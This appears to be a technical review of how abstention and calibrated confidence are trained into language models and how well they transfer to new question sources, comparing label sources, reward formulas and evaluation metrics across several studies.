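# Which properties of training data help honesty behaviors transfer to new domains

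## How abstention and calibration are trained, and what counts as transfer

A large language model learns to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. When a user asks for a fact the model hasn't learned, the model usually answers anyway, as fluently and specifically as when it is correct. Researchers call these plausible false answers hallucinations. One way to limit the harm is to train the model to indicate which of its answers are reliable.

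Abstention means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", because the model lacks the answer or the question has none. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence should be right. Both are only part of honesty, a term that *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) also applies to truthfulness, faithful explanation and the absence of deception.

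A training set for abstention or calibration contains a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of questions, but users ask about many things it doesn't cover. The behavior transfers if it also appears on questions unlike those in the set.

### Why a model answers when it does not know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an openly available model, DeepSeek-V3, for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They trace such errors first to pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from raw text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out by reasoning when the text barely contains them. They show that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining that fits the text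 well should err on at least about 20 percent of birthday facts, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, so later training could in principle remove the guessing.

Later training often does the opposite, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to grading. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give abstention no credit and one gives it partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points when t is 0.9. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t.

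This argument about incentives does not measure how much guessing the benchmarks cause. Experiments with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat the kinds of answers that score well, give more direct support. In *TruthRL* (2025), training with a right-or-wrong reward soon reduced abstention to nearly zero. Human raters may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward fitted to their judgments favors the same kind of answer.

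### Three forms of training example

The simplest training example is a refusal, a question followed by "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, describes a common method in which researchers collect a model's responses, replace the wrong or uncertain ones with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the result. The known risk is over-refusal, where the model also abstains on questions it could have answered.

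A second form keeps the answer and adds a confidence target, which is a number such as "Confidence: 30%". Choosing that number is most of the design work.

The third form has no fixed response to imitate. The training set holds questions and reference answers, the model writes an answer with a confidence, and a formula scores the pair. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

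reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a penalty that is smallest on average when q equals the true probability of being right. The same reward appears, rearranged as 2qc − q², in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and again in *RL-ARC* (2026). Rewards can train abstention as well: *TruthRL* gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

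### One question, sampled ten times

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times where a little-known composer was born. The model answers "Graz" seven times and "Linz" three times, and the reference answer is Linz. Those answers yield three different signals, each of which makes a different training example.

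| Signal | Value | Needs a reference answer? | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness label of the majority answer | wrong | yes | the question, then "I don't know" |
| Measured accuracy | 0.3 | yes | the question, then an answer with "Confidence: 30%" |
| Self-consistency | 0.7 | no | the question, then "Graz. Confidence: 70%" |

The correctness label depends on which answer the researcher grades. If the researcher grades the majority answer, the question counts as unknown, and the data don't record the three correct samples. If the researcher grades a single random sample, the question has a three in ten chance of counting as known, in which case the example would teach the model to answer "Linz".

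Measured accuracy keeps more of the information, but it is the chance that a new attempt at the question succeeds, which can differ from the right confidence in a particular answer. For "Graz", which is wrong, the right confidence is zero.

Self-consistency, the share of samples that agree, is the easiest signal to collect because nobody has to know the answer. For the composer question, it produces the worst example, a wrong answer with high confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) reduce this error in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They measure how often majority answers with a given level of agreement are right, and use that rate as the target. If majority answers with 0.7 agreement were right half the time, the composer question would get a target of 0.5. These targets are better on average, but 0.5 is still too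 high for this question, and the method requires graded questions, which self-consistency alone does not.

Training with a reward teaches the model something different again. Suppose the model still gets 30% of its answers right and states the same confidence q every time. Under the formula of Damani and colleagues, its average reward is 0.3 − [0.3(1−q)² + 0.7q²], which simplifies to 0.6q − q². The best q is 0.3, which earns 0.09, while a confidence of 0.7 earns −0.07. Under the scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better. *TIAR* (2026) derives the general rule that this scheme favors abstention whenever accuracy is below 0.5. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, answering earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model learns to guess.

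The choice of penalty matters too. Damani and colleagues prove that, under their formula, a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. They warn that the logarithmic score, another standard penalty, does not have this property when added to a correctness reward. On the composer question, for example, answering with an honest confidence of 0.3 earns about −0.31 on average with the logarithmic penalty, while a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence earns 0.

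Rewards also affect which answers the model gives. The three "Linz" samples score higher than the seven "Graz" samples at any confidence above zero, so training can raise the accuracy that the confidence is supposed to match. The self-consistency example in the table can lower accuracy, because it trains the model to repeat "Graz".

### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers judge stated confidence with three measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. The Brier score, averaged over all answers, reflects both ranking and calibration. Lower is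 better for both ECE and the Brier score.

Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three ways of attaching confidence to them.

| Stated confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 on the six right, 0.85 on the four wrong | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Training that moved a model from the first row to the second would reduce ECE to zero but leave the user unable to tell good answers from bad ones from the model's confidence. In the third row, the confidences perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, yet ECE is worse than in the first row.

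Real training runs show the same split. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models to estimate whether an answer is correct, with and without a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty cut average ECE from 29.9 to 10.8 percent but raised AUROC only from 70.2 to 71.6 percent. ECE values from different papers may not be directly comparable, because they depend on how researchers group the predictions. Kadavath and colleagues, for instance, use ten groups of equal size.

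The difference between ranking and calibration matters most when the questions change. If the new questions are easier than the training set, and the model still ranks its answers correctly but keeps its confidence at the old level, AUROC stays about the same while ECE gets worse because the confidences are now too low. If a paper reports only one of these metrics, whether the model appears to succeed can depend on which one it reports.

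### Three kinds of shift

"Out-of-domain" covers at least three kinds of change. The topic can change, as when a model that learned to state its confidence on trivia is given medical questions. The answer format can change, for example from multiple choice to free text. The task can also change, which Steyvers and colleagues test by training a model to rate its confidence in a single answer, then asking it which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Unanswerable questions are also a new task for a model that has only learned to judge answers to answerable ones. Kapoor and colleagues call this a shift in solvability.

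Many tests mix these changes. If a model is trained on short trivia answers and tested on a multiple-choice medical exam, both topic and format change, so a researcher cannot tell which one caused a drop in its score. Kapoor and colleagues isolate format by training on a free-text version of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and testing on the multiple-choice version, then doing the reverse. Difficulty can also change along with any of the three, which further complicates these tests.

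Measuring transfer also requires a baseline. The natural one is the same model before training, tested on the same new questions. A stricter baseline gives every question the same confidence, and the earliest study of trained verbalized confidence shows why it should be included.

### Two studies from 2022

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) aimed to make GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, write a calibrated confidence after each answer. They used arithmetic, where GPT-3's accuracy varies predictably with the type of problem. For each type of addition or subtraction problem, they recorded GPT-3's answers to 100 questions and used the share it got right as the confidence target for all 100, expressed in numbers or words. The target described a type of question, so the target for the composer example would be the model's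 accuracy on composers' birthplaces in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an easy sum can get a low target because most sums of its type are hard. They held the answers fixed and trained only the confidence.

Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two other sets. One contained questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, and the other contained multiplication and division. On the first, the Brier score was 0.220, against 0.341 for a constant confidence and 0.374 for the probability that the untrained model assigned to its own answer. On the second, it was 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153 and worse than the untrained model's 0.104. Their version of ECE on the second set was 0.190, more than twice the constant's 0.085. They conclude that calibration generalizes reasonably well to both sets, but this overstates the result on the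 second. The results also vary within the paper. A separate comparison puts the trained model at 0.290 on the first set and 0.127 on the second, which narrows its advantage over the constant on the first and gives it one on the second. They note that the model was underconfident on the first set, where its median accuracy was 65 percent against 21 percent in training, and that neither the content nor the format of the questions had shifted much.

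Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, instead trained a model to estimate, before it proposes any answer, whether it will answer correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and turned every answer into a training example, so a question with 20 right and 10 wrong answers produced 20 copies labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The ten samples for the composer question would give three "I know" copies and seven "I don't know" copies, which together act as a target of 0.3. A small output added to the model produced the estimate. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gain. They acknowledge that measured accuracy can mislead about what a model knows, since a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be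 right about three times in four by picking at random. On other tasks, the trained estimate kept part of its ability to rank questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly, but it was often poorly calibrated.

Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, was more principled than their own method, but they chose supervised training because it was easier to run. Since 2025, several groups have trained models with that kind of reward. Kapoor and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues later tested shifts in topic, format and task that the 2022 papers barely touched. The models have changed too. Damani and colleagues, citing the AbstentionBench team among others, report that reinforcement learning for reasoning tends to worsen calibration, so the sizes of the 2022 effects are a poor guide to current models.

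The two studies show that a designer of training data has to choose the source of the label, which can be a reference answer, agreement among samples or some other signal inside the model. The designer also has to choose the range of topics, answer formats and confidence tasks, and the reasons for abstaining that the examples illustrate. The share of refusals, the spread of confidence values and the amount of ordinary instruction data (general examples with no lesson about uncertainty) may matter as well. Most targets in the training set of Lin and colleagues were low, which fits the underconfidence on easier questions. But the set also covered only one subject and one confidence task, so the experiment cannot show how much of the error a wider spread of targets would have removed.

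## Labels made by grading the model's own answers

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows something is to ask it and check its reply against a reference answer. Several groups have built refusal data this way since 2023. Each grade determines what one training example teaches, so grading mistakes and later changes in the model affect the behavior it learns.

### One question, one answer, one label

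In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) put each question from a set with reference answers to the model once. If the reply matches the reference, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" set. Each training target consists of the reference answer, the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. They fine-tune the model on both sets together. Afterwards, the model answers a new question, the researchers append the same prompt, and the model completes it.

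The model answers the composer question from the previous section correctly ("Linz") three times in ten. On a single attempt it will probably answer "Graz", and the target becomes "Linz", then "I am unsure". If it answers "Linz", the target becomes "Linz", then "I am sure". Every answer in the training set is right, so the model can't learn when to say it is unsure by noticing mistakes. It has to rely on something about the question, or on how low a probability it assigns to the reference answer.

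To test transfer across topics, Zhang and colleagues trained on half the subject areas of two data sets, ParaRel (short factual questions) and MMLU, and tested on the other half. They scored average precision, which is high when the model's most confident answers are correct. On the unseen topics, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers in four of six comparisons. The largest model, LLaMA-13B, gained 13 points on ParaRel and 10 on MMLU, while LLaMA-7B lost 3.5 points on ParaRel and OpenLLaMA-3B lost 1.3 on MMLU. The confidence behind these scores combines the "sure" completion with the probability of the answer, so the gains can't be attributed to the completion alone.

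### Ten answers instead of one

If the model answers the composer question only once, the label depends on chance. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, sample ten answers to each question and compute the share that are correct. Their simplest construction, Absolute, counts a question as known if that share reaches a threshold. In the main experiments the threshold was one correct answer in ten, so the composer question would get the target "Linz", and only a question that the model missed ten times would get a refusal. The Confidence construction uses the same threshold but puts the measured share in front of known answers, as in "I'm about 30% confident". The Multisample construction makes each sample a separate training example, much as Kadavath and colleagues did for their P(IK) estimate, and replaces each wrong answer with a refusal.

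Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and tested it on held-out trivia and three other sets of short factual questions. Non-AmbigQA contains general questions with one clear answer. PUQA asks about scientific papers from 2023, which the model cannot have seen. PKQA contains questions that the model is very likely to know. In the table, "declined" is the share of questions the trained model refused, out of those that the original model failed and the trained model still doesn't get right. "Over-refused" is the share it refused out of those that the original model answered correctly.

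| Training examples | TriviaQA: declined / over-refused | Non-AmbigQA: declined / over-refused | PUQA: declined | PKQA: over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt allowing refusals | 33.8 / 12.5 | 19.8 / 5.0 | 28.9 | 1.5 |
| Absolute | 47.7 / 9.9 | 31.0 / 9.8 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| Confidence, as a number | 61.1 / 12.4 | 47.3 / 12.2 | 87.3 | 5.1 |
| Multisample | 67.7 / 15.9 | 64.7 / 24.4 | 86.2 | 9.4 |

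Abstention carried over to new sources of questions, and it carried over better when the training data recorded how often the model was right. The Absolute and Confidence constructions give refusals to the same questions and differ only in the wording of the known answers, yet the model declined 34 percent of PUQA questions with Absolute and 87 percent with Confidence. Multisample kept most of its refusals on Non-AmbigQA, but its over-refusal rose from 16 to 24 percent. It also uses ten times as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. PUQA is a fairly easy test because all its questions are unknown and of one kind, so a model could do well by recognizing the kind. The question format never changed, so the experiment supports transfer only across collections of short factual questions.

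### Why refusals spread to questions outside the training set

A refusal target concerns one question, so it isn't obvious why training on a few thousand of them should affect any others. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. When a training question is familiar, pretraining has already linked it to its answer, and fine-tuning can build on that link. When the question is unfamiliar, there is little to build on. The model can still reduce its training loss by learning what sort of response unfamiliar questions receive, and giving that response to all of them. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as

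P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target or reward for example i, and L is the training loss. P_unf doesn't depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning it equals the mix of targets that the unfamiliar examples carry. If they all carry "I don't know", the blind guess is "I don't know". If they carry reference answers, the blind guess is an answer of the right type with invented content, which is a hallucination.

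They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the targets of the unfamiliar examples. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they made the correct options of the unfamiliar examples half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions drifted toward the same split. For TriviaQA, they measured familiarity by sampling 12 answers per question before training. A model trained with refusals on unfamiliar questions declined more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model trained with the same number of refusals, placed without regard to familiarity, declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. So the model learned when to decline from the placement of the refusals, not their number.

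Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. With a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but abstained when abstaining earned 0.

The account fits a result from Yang and colleagues. They trained a comparison model on the same 8,000 trivia questions with reference answers in place of refusals. About a quarter of those answers were ones the model could hardly have known, and its accuracy on PKQA fell from 100 to 88 percent. But Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same data set as their training questions so that only familiarity would vary. Their experiments explain how refusal transfers to other unfamiliar trivia questions. For it to transfer to medical or legal questions, the model must also represent unfamiliarity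 in a similar way across subjects, which they did not test. They also say that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and leaves open the partly familiar ones. The composer question, with three right answers in ten, is partly familiar.

### A label belongs to one model at one moment

If placement matters this much, a refusal set built from one model's answers is the wrong set for a model that has learned different facts. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat answers 54.0 percent of a TriviaQA test set correctly and Llama 3 8B Instruct answers 66.8 percent. Labels made from the two models' answers would therefore disagree on at least 12.8 percent of the questions, and on more if the weaker model knows some answers that the stronger one doesn't. A model trained on a stronger model's labels would see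 reference answers to questions it can't answer, which teaches it to guess, while a model trained on a weaker model's labels would learn to decline questions it can answer.

This also complicates comparisons between models. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) argues that standard classification scores are a poor way to rank models by honesty, because the proportion of known questions differs between models. It also notes that nobody can observe how many declined questions a model would have answered correctly. Yang and colleagues handle this by comparing each model with its own earlier version. They describe training as a step from one version to the next and make the labels from the earlier version's answers, although the trained model is the later version.

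### Opposite labels for similar questions, and labels that go stale

Zhu and colleagues studied training data in which "I don't know" replaces the answer wherever the model was mostly wrong. They attribute this method to Zhang and colleagues, although their paper, *R-Tuning*, mainly keeps the answer and adds "I am unsure". Zhu and colleagues report that with plain correctness labels, the share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly fell from 45 to 29 percent. They attribute the over-refusal to two faults in the labels.

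One fault is that similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model guesses the birthplace of one minor composer correctly and of another incorrectly. The training set then teaches it to answer one question and decline the other, although its internal representations of the two are almost the same. Zhu and colleagues call this a static conflict. They counted the refusal examples whose representations had a close neighbor (cosine similarity above 0.97) among the known examples, and found a substantial number across several models and data sets. Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the measurement because it relies on the probability of the right word changing discontinuously as the representation changes. That probability is a smooth function of the representation, and the jump comes from the cutoff that turns it into a yes or no.

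The other fault, which they call a dynamic conflict, is that training changes what the model can answer while the labels stay fixed. To measure this, they briefly fine-tuned the model on questions it already answered correctly and consistently, then graded it again on everything. Among questions on which the model had scored below 0.5, scores rose on up to 69 percent in MMLU and on 12 to 23 percent in TriviaQA, depending on how many questions they used for fine-tuning. These figures include even tiny improvements. The MMLU score is the probability of the right option, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts, though the model still hardly knows the answer. The problem therefore probably affects fewer than 69 percent of these questions, and fewer still in free-text trivia.

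Their remedy, called CRaFT, filters the training set in two steps. It first discards unknown questions whose score rose during the rehearsal. It then keeps the known questions on which the model's answers are most certain and the unknown questions on which they are least certain, measuring certainty for free-text questions by the similarity among ten sampled answers. This separates the two groups, but it also leaves confident mistakes out of the refusal examples, and those are the errors that a user most needs a warning about. A question that the model gets wrong in the same way ten times has the highest certainty, so it is the least likely to become a refusal example.

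Zhu and colleagues compare models with a score equal to c − w·(c₀/w₀), where c and w are the percentages of questions that the trained model answers correctly and wrongly, and c₀ and w₀ are the same percentages for the original model. If the original model declined questions at random, c and w would shrink in the same proportion and the score would be zero. The table shows the tests on new data. For ARC, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions, they trained on MMLU, which is also multiple choice. For Natural Questions, which asks for short free-text answers, they trained on TriviaQA, which does too. Each cell gives the percentages correct and wrong, with the score in brackets.

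| Test set and model | Original model | Prompt allowing refusals | Plain correctness labels | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Llama 2 7B | 53.9 / 46.0 (0) | 44.4 / 35.7 (2.6) | 55.8 / 38.1 (11.1) | 54.7 / 35.9 (12.6) |
| ARC, Llama 3 8B | 80.6 / 19.5 (0) | 65.3 / 14.4 (5.6) | 79.4 / 16.2 (12.2) | 74.1 / 12.7 (21.4) |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B | 29.3 / 70.7 (0) | 20.8 / 38.6 (4.8) | 16.2 / 27.6 (4.7) | 15.8 / 22.4 (6.5) |
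| Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B | 40.3 / 59.7 (0) | 31.1 / 38.6 (5.0) | 17.2 / 25.6 (−0.1) | 19.0 / 27.5 (0.4) |

CRaFT scores higher than plain correctness labels in all four rows, and also in the four tests on held-out questions from the training sources. In seven of the eight settings, the share of correct answers fell, and the score rose because wrong answers fell by a larger proportion. On held-out MMLU questions, for example, Llama 3 declined about 37 percent of questions after CRaFT and about 15 percent after training on plain labels. In these results, models trained with CRaFT decline more often and choose better when to do so, although Zhu and colleagues present the method as a cure for over-refusal.

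On Natural Questions, Llama 3 did better with a simple instruction that allowed it to decline than with either kind of training. After CRaFT it scored 0.4, close to what random refusals would give, compared with 21.5 on held-out trivia. The labels can't be the whole reason, because training on unmodified reference answers also damaged the model, which then scored −11.7 on Natural Questions. Fine-tuning on trivia seems to have made it lose knowledge whatever the targets were. Using both filters helped Llama 3 on MMLU, where it scored 34.0, compared with 27.2 and 25.0 for each filter alone, but Llama 2 did better on ARC with either filter alone than with both.

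### Grading errors and the strength of the training signal

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), from a team at NAVER Cloud, Seoul National University and KAIST, describes knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, a method that keeps more of the information in the grades. The researchers ask the model each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt each time, and compute the share s of correct answers. Each example then counts in training with weight (5s + 1)/6, so a question the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it always misses. When all five answers are wrong, the target is the reference answer followed by a special "I don't know" marker. A question the model has a 30 percent chance of answering correctly, like the one about the composer, gets the marker about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), compared with 70 percent when a single attempt decides.

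The team also compared three ways of grading the answers, a choice other studies of refusal data tend to treat as settled. Exact matching marks "NYC" wrong when the reference is "New York City". A more lenient method counts overlapping words, and a third uses another language model to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. The team checked all three against one person's judgments of 500 answers, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with each.

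| Grading method | Agreement with human, general / medical questions | Science questions labeled unknown | Correct science answers that the trained model marks "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63% / 71% | 40% | 19% |
| Word overlap | 82% / 84% | 26% | 11% |
| Language model as judge | 93% / 94% | 14% | 4% |

Strict grading labeled nearly three times as many science questions unknown as the language-model judge did, and the model trained on the strict labels expressed doubt about more of its correct answers. The language-model judge also graded the final tests, which may favor the model trained on its labels. Still, the grading methods ranked in the same order on the general and medical questions, and that order matches their ranking by agreement with the human.

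On general questions, R-Tuning marked 50 percent of its correct answers "I don't know", and knowledge-weighted training marked 11 percent. A version with the same labels as knowledge-weighted training but equal weights marked 22 percent, so the labels account for more of the improvement than the weights do. But knowledge-weighted training misses more errors. It marked 56 percent of wrong answers to general questions, compared with 90 percent for R-Tuning, and only 22 percent of wrong answers to science questions.

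The team then tested the model trained on general questions, without further training, on RefuNQ and SelfAware, two sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. This changes the task as well as the source of the questions.

| Test set and method | Correct answers marked "I don't know" | Answerable questions marked | Unanswerable questions marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefuNQ, R-Tuning | 73% | 88% | 95% |
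| RefuNQ, knowledge-weighted | 20% | 47% | 67% |
| SelfAware, R-Tuning | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| SelfAware, knowledge-weighted | 17% | 42% | 16% |

The main results, in the left-hand column, favor knowledge weighting on both sets. The other two columns, from an appendix, are more mixed. On RefuNQ, the knowledge-weighted model marks unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, and by a wider margin than R-Tuning does. On SelfAware, it marks 42 percent of answerable questions but only 16 percent of unanswerable ones. R-Tuning makes the same error by a smaller margin. One likely explanation is that the only reason for doubt in the training set was a fact the model lacked, and a question with no answer may not resemble a missing fact. On this evidence, the doubt that correctness labels teach carries over to other factual questions, but only sometimes to questions without an answer.

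### Training a model to judge answers

Kapoor and colleagues had already used graded answers differently in 2024. Each of their training examples contains a question, the model's own answer, and whether that answer is correct. For the composer question, the example would contain the answer "Graz" and the label "no". Unlike the refusal sets of Zhang and colleagues, this set includes wrong answers, so the model can learn to compare the answer with the question. The researchers read the probability that an answer is correct from the model's internal scores, not from a number the model writes out.

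They drew about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, including science exams, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, and set aside 2,000 examples for a final rescaling of the confidences. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded the free-text answers. On five MMLU subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from those of human graders by 8.7 points on average, compared with 16.8 points when answers were graded by searching them for the reference text. The 2026 comparison of grading methods also suggests that grading by a language model is closer to human grading than text matching is.

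Kapoor and colleagues tried three ways of learning from the labels. The first trained a probe, a small classifier on the model's last layer, and left the model itself frozen. The second used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, so the model's internal features can change. The third combined LoRA with a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct. On multiple-choice questions, the probe was enough to beat methods without training. On free-text questions, it was clearly worse than LoRA with the prompt. The original features therefore contain some information about correctness, but free-text answers required training that changed those features.

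The paper's best-known finding is that 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the simpler methods on free-text MMLU and come close to the performance reached with the full set. More examples kept helping, but the gains were smaller after about 5,000. The smaller sets were drawn from a varied mixture, so 1,000 questions from a single benchmark might not work as well.

The penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions improved calibration far more than ranking. It is based on the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' probabilities for the words of the answer. A symmetric version worked better than either version that measured the difference in only one direction.

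They then tested four shifts.

- **Topic:** the training mixture contained almost no social science, but the estimates were about as good on social science questions as on other subjects.
- **Format:** LoRA with the prompt did almost as well after a switch between multiple choice and free text as it did without one. Moving from multiple choice to free text was the harder direction, and there the frozen probe failed to carry over.
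- **Solvability:** on SelfAware, the trained models gave unanswerable questions lower confidence than the untrained models did.
- **Task:** on 62 easy programming problems, with no code in the training data, AUROC rose from 57 to 80 percent for Llama 2 7B, from 66 to 85 for Mistral 7B, and from 47 to 70 for its instruction-tuned version. Calibration error improved greatly for Mistral 7B and got slightly worse for the other two.

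The programming result calls for caution because Llama 2 7B solved only two of 62 problems (3.2 percent), so its AUROC depends on where those two answers fall in the ranking. The Mistral figures are based on 17 and 13 correct solutions. The format result is the strongest because the subject matter stayed the same and the researchers tested both directions on six models.

The 2026 results on SelfAware qualify the solvability finding. Kapoor and colleagues found that trained models were less confident than untrained ones, which is a weak standard when the untrained model is overconfident. The NAVER team compared answerable with unanswerable questions and found the marker on the wrong ones. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Kapoor and colleagues trained on 16 benchmarks with the model's own mistakes, while the NAVER team trained on one benchmark with reference answers.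 Together, though, they make it unsafe to assume that training on correctness labels teaches a model to recognize unanswerable questions. The models that Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned also date from 2023, before developers began training models heavily for long reasoning.

### Whose answers, and whose judgment

Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did, contrary to Kadavath and colleagues' suggestion that models are best at evaluating their own answers. Generic sentence embeddings, which represent only the text of the question and answer, did about as well as the frozen probe. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these correctness estimates are probably not specific to one model, and suggest that one strong model could judge many others, including closed ones, given a small set of graded answers.

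They also checked how much the judge relies on the answer. They kept each correctness label but swapped the model's answer for an incorrect option, so that only the question could predict the label. The resulting judge did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than one trained on the real answers. A judge therefore learns partly which kinds of question tend to be answered wrongly, and that depends on which model's errors the labels record.

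This is compatible with the finding that refusal labels are specific to one model. "Graz is wrong" is about the composer, so it holds whichever model wrote the answer or trains on the label, whereas "I don't know where he was born" is about a particular model. A refusal set therefore has to be made from the answers of the model being trained, while a judge can learn from another model's graded answers, within limits.

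The limits again come from the blind guess. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict whether short answers were correct, and controlled the labels on the unfamiliar questions. When all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, the model went on to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. When they were all incorrect, it rated unfamiliar answers as incorrect. The source of the answers can produce this pattern by accident. A strong model gives many correct answers that a weaker judge can't verify, and training on them teaches the judge to rate unfamiliar answers as correct. When the judge learns from its own answers, the unfamiliar ones are mostly wrong, so it learns to rate unfamiliar answers lower. In a test on long texts, Kang and colleagues found that a judge trained on GPT-3.5's writing vastly overrated unfamiliar material, while one trained on samples from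 its own base model did not. The cross-model result of Kapoor and colleagues doesn't test a wide gap in knowledge, because Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B are close in size.

Keeping the judge separate also avoids stale labels. Kapoor and colleagues use one set of weights to answer and another to estimate confidence, so training the judge does not change the answers it has to judge. They would prefer a single model that does both, but warn that its correctness labels would then change during training. Zhu and colleagues later measured this dynamic conflict. Damani and colleagues avoid stale labels by training with a reward, grading each answer when the model produces it. This requires a reference answer or a reliable grader for every question at every step.

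## Internal confidence signals as training targets

A correctness label requires a reference answer, and many subjects don't have enough of them to train on. Signals from the model itself can substitute for these labels. One is how much its sampled answers agree. Another is its hidden states, the activations inside the model as it reads a question, which tend to differ between questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. Because these signals measure the model's confidence in an answer, their value as training targets depends on how often the model is confidently wrong and how many reference answers it takes to correct for those mistakes.

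### Agreement, entropy and distance

To measure self-consistency, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, start from the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next word. They then sample k more answers and compute

confidence(q) = (1/k) · Σ s(rᵢ, r̃)

where r̃ is the greedy answer, rᵢ is the i-th sample, and s is 1 if the two mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. For the composer question, the greedy answer would most likely be "Graz". The ten terms are then seven ones and three zeros, and the target is 0.7, although the model is right only three times in ten. The reference answer, Linz, appears nowhere in the formula. If the model had answered "Graz" all ten times, the target would be 1.0 for a question it never gets right, and drawing more samples would not lower it.

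Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, sort M sampled answers into groups with the same meaning, using a second model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. They then compute

SE(q) = −Σ (|Cⱼ|/M) · ln(|Cⱼ|/M)

where |Cⱼ| is the number of answers in group j. An earlier method from Zhang and colleagues counted distinct strings, so "Graz" and "He was born in Graz" raised the entropy even though they agree.

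The table applies both formulas to four possible sets of ten samples, assuming that the greedy answer matches the majority.

| Ten samples (reference answer: Linz) | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Graz, 3 Linz | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7 Graz, 3 other wrong towns | 0 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 10 Graz | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 Linz | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

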